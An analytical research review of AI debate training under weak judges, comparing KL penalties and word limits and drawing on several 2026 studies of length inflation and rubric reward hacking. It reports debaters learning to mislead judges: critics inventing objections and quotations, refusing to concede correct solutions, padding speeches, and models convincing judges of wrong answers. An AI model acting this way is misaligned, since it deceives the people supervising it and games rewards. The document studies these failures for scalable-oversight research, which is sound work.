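Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A proposer solves the problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and in the longer format the proposer replies. The same model plays both parts, with a different prompt for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model, judges whether the proposer's final answer is correct. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debaters' model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

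For each problem, the training code picks one speech at random. It generates the earlier speeches once, samples several versions of the chosen speech, and continues each version to a verdict. Only the chosen speech contributes to the update. So about half of the updates train the opening solution in a two-speech debate, and about a third in a three-speech debate.

A developer who added a KL penalty to this procedure would have to decide which tokens it covers. If it covered only the chosen speech, training would not account for the extra penalty that a false opening adds in the rebuttal. The same mistake made B's false opening more common in the train debate. Since the code already samples a rebuttal for every version of the opening, the developer could include the rebuttal's log-ratio with little extra computation.

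| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a two-speech debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more. Without an opponent, accuracy fell after its peak as the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate's main benefit emerges during training, which may be why Arcadia Alignment gained so little by selecting stronger critiques.

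The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the comparison is somewhat uneven because the debate figure pools four runs, the figure without an opponent pools three, and the figure for known answers comes from one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate peaks higher than the other judge-based method. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

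All the debate runs limited the length of critiques and rebuttals, but not of opening solutions. The prompt stated the limit, and each word beyond it reduced the reward by a fixed amount. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They blame both the judge's bias towards long answers and the critic's advantage of seeing the solution before speaking.

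Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all stabilised training and gave similar peak accuracy, but they did not make the critic honest. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. With 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held up. In the other 2026 experiment on competition mathematics, the critic learned to mislead its judge despite a tight cap on every text, so a short limit is evidently not enough by itself to keep a critic honest.

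Two of the published critiques, written under the 100-word limit, show why. In one, the proposer minimised an expression by assuming that a certain boundary value was possible. The critic pointed out that a cubic equation has only one real root at that value, but the problem needs three, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In the other, the critic attacked a correct solution by inventing an objection to how it handled a special case. The two critiques were about the same length, so a word limit could not separate them. The judge happened to check the algebra and rejected the invented objection.

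According to Kenton and colleagues, a drawback of the limit is that it stops the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where a fuller explanation might help the judge. Their results do not show how much this matters, since accuracy was no better at 150 words than at 50. Competition problems may also be a poor test, because the judge can often work out the answer itself.

In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic according to the true answer. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. If so, a longer critique might not have helped much.

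In some runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. With two speeches, the critic relied on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. A third speech helped, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with two.

### What the study cannot show about KL

Kenton and colleagues describe their training method only as a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. They disclose no KL coefficient and do not say whether the reward or the loss included a KL penalty, so the study cannot isolate the effect of one. The critic's runaway growth in length would be good evidence that a KL penalty cannot control length if training used a strong one, but if it used none, the growth shows only what happens without a penalty.

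The missing coefficient also matters for one of the more encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. A reference model given the same prompt would also give wrong answers, so a KL penalty would have pulled the proposer back towards them.

The pull might have been weak. If the prompted reference model gave the right answer 10% of the time, and then explained it much as the trained model would, always giving the right answer would add 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, that lowers the reward by 0.115, much less than a verdict is worth. A change of style throughout the solution could have added far more.

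### Word limits and KL penalties compared

Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to a debater's chance of winning for every 100 extra tokens, whatever they contain. Write g for the gain per token, here 0.0005, and suppose the reference model's speech lengths are roughly normal with standard deviation σ. The best policy multiplies the probability of each length L by exp(gL/β) and rescales. This moves the whole distribution up by

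g · σ² / β tokens

and adds

g² · σ² / (2β²) nats

of KL divergence. With σ = 100 and β = 0.05, speeches grow by 100 tokens and the divergence is half a nat. The debater gains 0.05 in win reward and loses 0.025 to the penalty.

If the judge favours whichever debater writes more, the advantages cancel, as they did with the emphatic style, and two equally matched debaters each get 0.475 instead of 0.5.

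A higher β reduces the growth, but it also suppresses useful changes. Suppose the reference model would raise a sound objection 1% of the time, and raising it adds 0.2 to the chance of winning. The last column of the table shows how often the best policy raises that objection.

| β | Growth in speech length | KL divergence from the growth | Frequency of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 250 tokens | 3.1 nats | More than 99% |
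| 0.05 | 100 tokens | 0.5 nats | 36% |
| 0.10 | 50 tokens | 0.1 nats | 7% |
| 0.25 | 20 tokens | 0.02 nats | 2% |

A KL penalty strong enough to hold growth to 20 tokens would leave the debater raising the objection barely more often than its reference model does. A word limit avoids this trade-off because, within the limit, it doesn't penalize a rare objection more than a common one. But it doesn't penalize a rare lie more either, so a developer might want both a word limit and a KL penalty.

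The length limit and the KL penalty also respond differently when the judge favors longer speeches more strongly. Suppose each token over the limit lowers the reward by 0.001. A critic that gains 0.0005 per token from padding will stop at the limit, but it will still go 100 tokens over to explain a subtle flaw if the explanation adds more than 0.1 to its chance of winning. If padding instead gained 0.0015 per token, every token past the limit would increase the net reward, and the limit would no longer restrain length. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.05, the same change in the judge would make speeches 300 tokens longer, so the restraint would weaken but not disappear.

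The KL penalty also depends on how long the reference model's speeches are. If that model already writes 400-word critiques, the penalty gives the critic no reason to write shorter ones. Stating a word limit in the prompt that both models read will usually make the reference model write less, so the penalty then pulls the critic towards short speeches, even before any deduction for extra words.

The word limit in these experiments covered only what the judge would see, so the critic could reason privately at any length before speaking. A KL penalty, however, normally covers every token the model writes. If a critic reasons for 4,000 tokens and departs from the reference model by an average of 0.005 nats per token, the reasoning alone adds 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty for those 20 nats is as large as the reward for a verdict. A developer could exempt the reasoning, but the penalty would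 then no longer equal the divergence of everything the model writes, and the earlier results about the best policy would not carry over directly.

### Longer answers without an opponent

Training a model to give single answers can create strong pressure towards length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for conversation with rewards from a learned scoring model. On one set of test questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

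The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. After GRPO's rescaling of rewards, each nat of KL divergence offset at most about 0.0005 of the original reward. This is a hundredth of the β = 0.05 in the examples above, so the result shows only that a very weak penalty doesn't stop growth in length.

The smaller model's results suggest that some of the extra length added no substance. The model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on a test that does not correct for length. On a test that does, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9, while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

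Li and colleagues also compared ways of penalising length. When they subtracted a length term from the reward, the models quickly learned to write very short answers, and quality fell at every penalty strength they tried. Multiplying the reward by a factor that falls with length worked better. With this factor, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training, and scored slightly higher than the same model trained without it (92.8 against 90.6).

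Multiplying the reward by a length factor might also suit debate, because a losing debater's reward of zero stays zero however short its speech is. The debaters' rewards would then no longer add up to 1. Kenton and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length, but only above a threshold, so a critic gains nothing by making its speech shorter than that threshold.

Scoring by checklist seems to encourage length in a different way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a judge check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something, and the average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Strong judges that used the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The answers had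 become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The paper presents the link between length and lower quality only as a correlation. A debate judge who counts objections could give a critic a similar incentive to list many weak ones.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models on medical checklists, with no effective KL penalty. Average answers grew from about 1,900–2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token cap, although one run collapsed to about one token. The training logs listed a KL coefficient of 0.1, so a reader who saw only the logs would have concluded that lengths had doubled despite a substantial penalty. Plesner and colleagues explain that the coefficient never entered the objective.

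Training can shorten responses as well as lengthen them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO shortened its responses almost to nothing, because it could earn the reward with a bare answer. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning and left out their length penalty, responses grew without limit. This fits the covariance formula, in which length rises or falls depending on whether longer or shorter responses earn more reward.

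None of these models faced an opponent who could tell the judge that an answer was padded. Debate in principle provides one, but that could not restrain the unlimited critic in a two-speech debate, because the critic spoke last.

### A penalised prover that barely moved

Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate is the clearest case of debate training with a stated KL penalty. The prover divides a claim about a long text into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each sub-claim a probability. Guan and Hou trained the prover using GRPO with this penalty, while the estimator learned directly from the answers of another model acting as an oracle.

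With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat and its average reward was mostly negative. With 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reward stayed near zero. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5, even though it was given the text.

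The prover's flat divergence does not show that the KL penalty held it in place. The earlier ceiling limits a successful policy's divergence to its gain in reward divided by β. If training finds no gain, the ceiling is zero for every β, so we would expect the divergence to stay flat.

Noisy rewards can also produce the same best policy as a stronger penalty. Suppose a move adds 0.2 to the prover's expected reward when the oracle is right, but the oracle gives the opposite label 40% of the time. The expected advantage shrinks to (0.6 − 0.4) · 0.2, or 0.04. If the reference model makes the move 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.05 makes it only 2.2% of the time, with a divergence of about 0.005 nats. A perfect oracle with β = 0.25 would give the same frequency and divergence, so the KL curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

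The small number of updates is another possible cause. Training with the smallest model lasted up to 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover received at most 20 updates. With a small learning rate, so few updates might leave almost any model close to where it began. The models may also have been too small to write useful sub-claims about texts of several thousand words. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not merely a matter of scale, yet they list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes.

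They do not give the KL coefficient β and report no run without the penalty, which would have been the simplest test of its effect. If the prover had changed just as little with β set to zero, the penalty could not have been the cause. For later experiments, they suggest first training the estimator to give reliable probabilities, then resuming joint training with measures that include a stricter KL penalty. A stricter penalty might help if the prover started to change too quickly, but in these runs it hardly changed.

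### Measurements that debate studies lack

A useful record would give each speech's KL divergence, length, position in the debate and speaker role. It should separate private reasoning from the text the judge reads. Computing exact next-token divergences would require only one extra pass through the reference model per speech. A single average for the whole run cannot show whether a critic diverges most in its last speech, or whether a proposer's solutions drift a little at every token.

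Mathematics problems would also let developers compare honest and dishonest play directly. A critic can win by pointing to a real error when the solution is wrong, but can usually win only by misleading the judge when it is correct. Developers could compare the KL divergence of winning critiques in the two cases to learn whether the penalty restrains honest or dishonest play more. They would also have to check the critiques, since a critic may attack a wrong answer for an invented reason.

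Researchers need to test the judge's preference for length separately. They could add neutral text to existing speeches, show the judge both versions, and record how much the extra words change its verdict. This would give an estimate of g, and the reference model's speeches would give σ. Together with β, these predict how much longer speeches should become under a summed penalty. Much larger growth would suggest another cause, such as an error in the KL estimate or padding that hides a false claim.

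Plotting accuracy against KL divergence, as well as against training steps, would help to explain the main result of Kenton and colleagues. Their learning rate for debate was a quarter of the rate they used for training without an opponent. The lower rate alone could have slowed the drift away from the starting model, and so slowed the decline in accuracy. If debate still gave higher accuracy at the same divergence, the difference would be due to the opponent.

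The most direct test of the summed penalty would be to train debaters on four-speech and sixteen-speech debates, with and without the penalty, using the same β in both formats. If the theory is right, departures from the reference model that are spread across many speeches, such as an emphatic style, should weaken in the longer format, while a false claim made once and seldom challenged should survive. Each version would need several random seeds.
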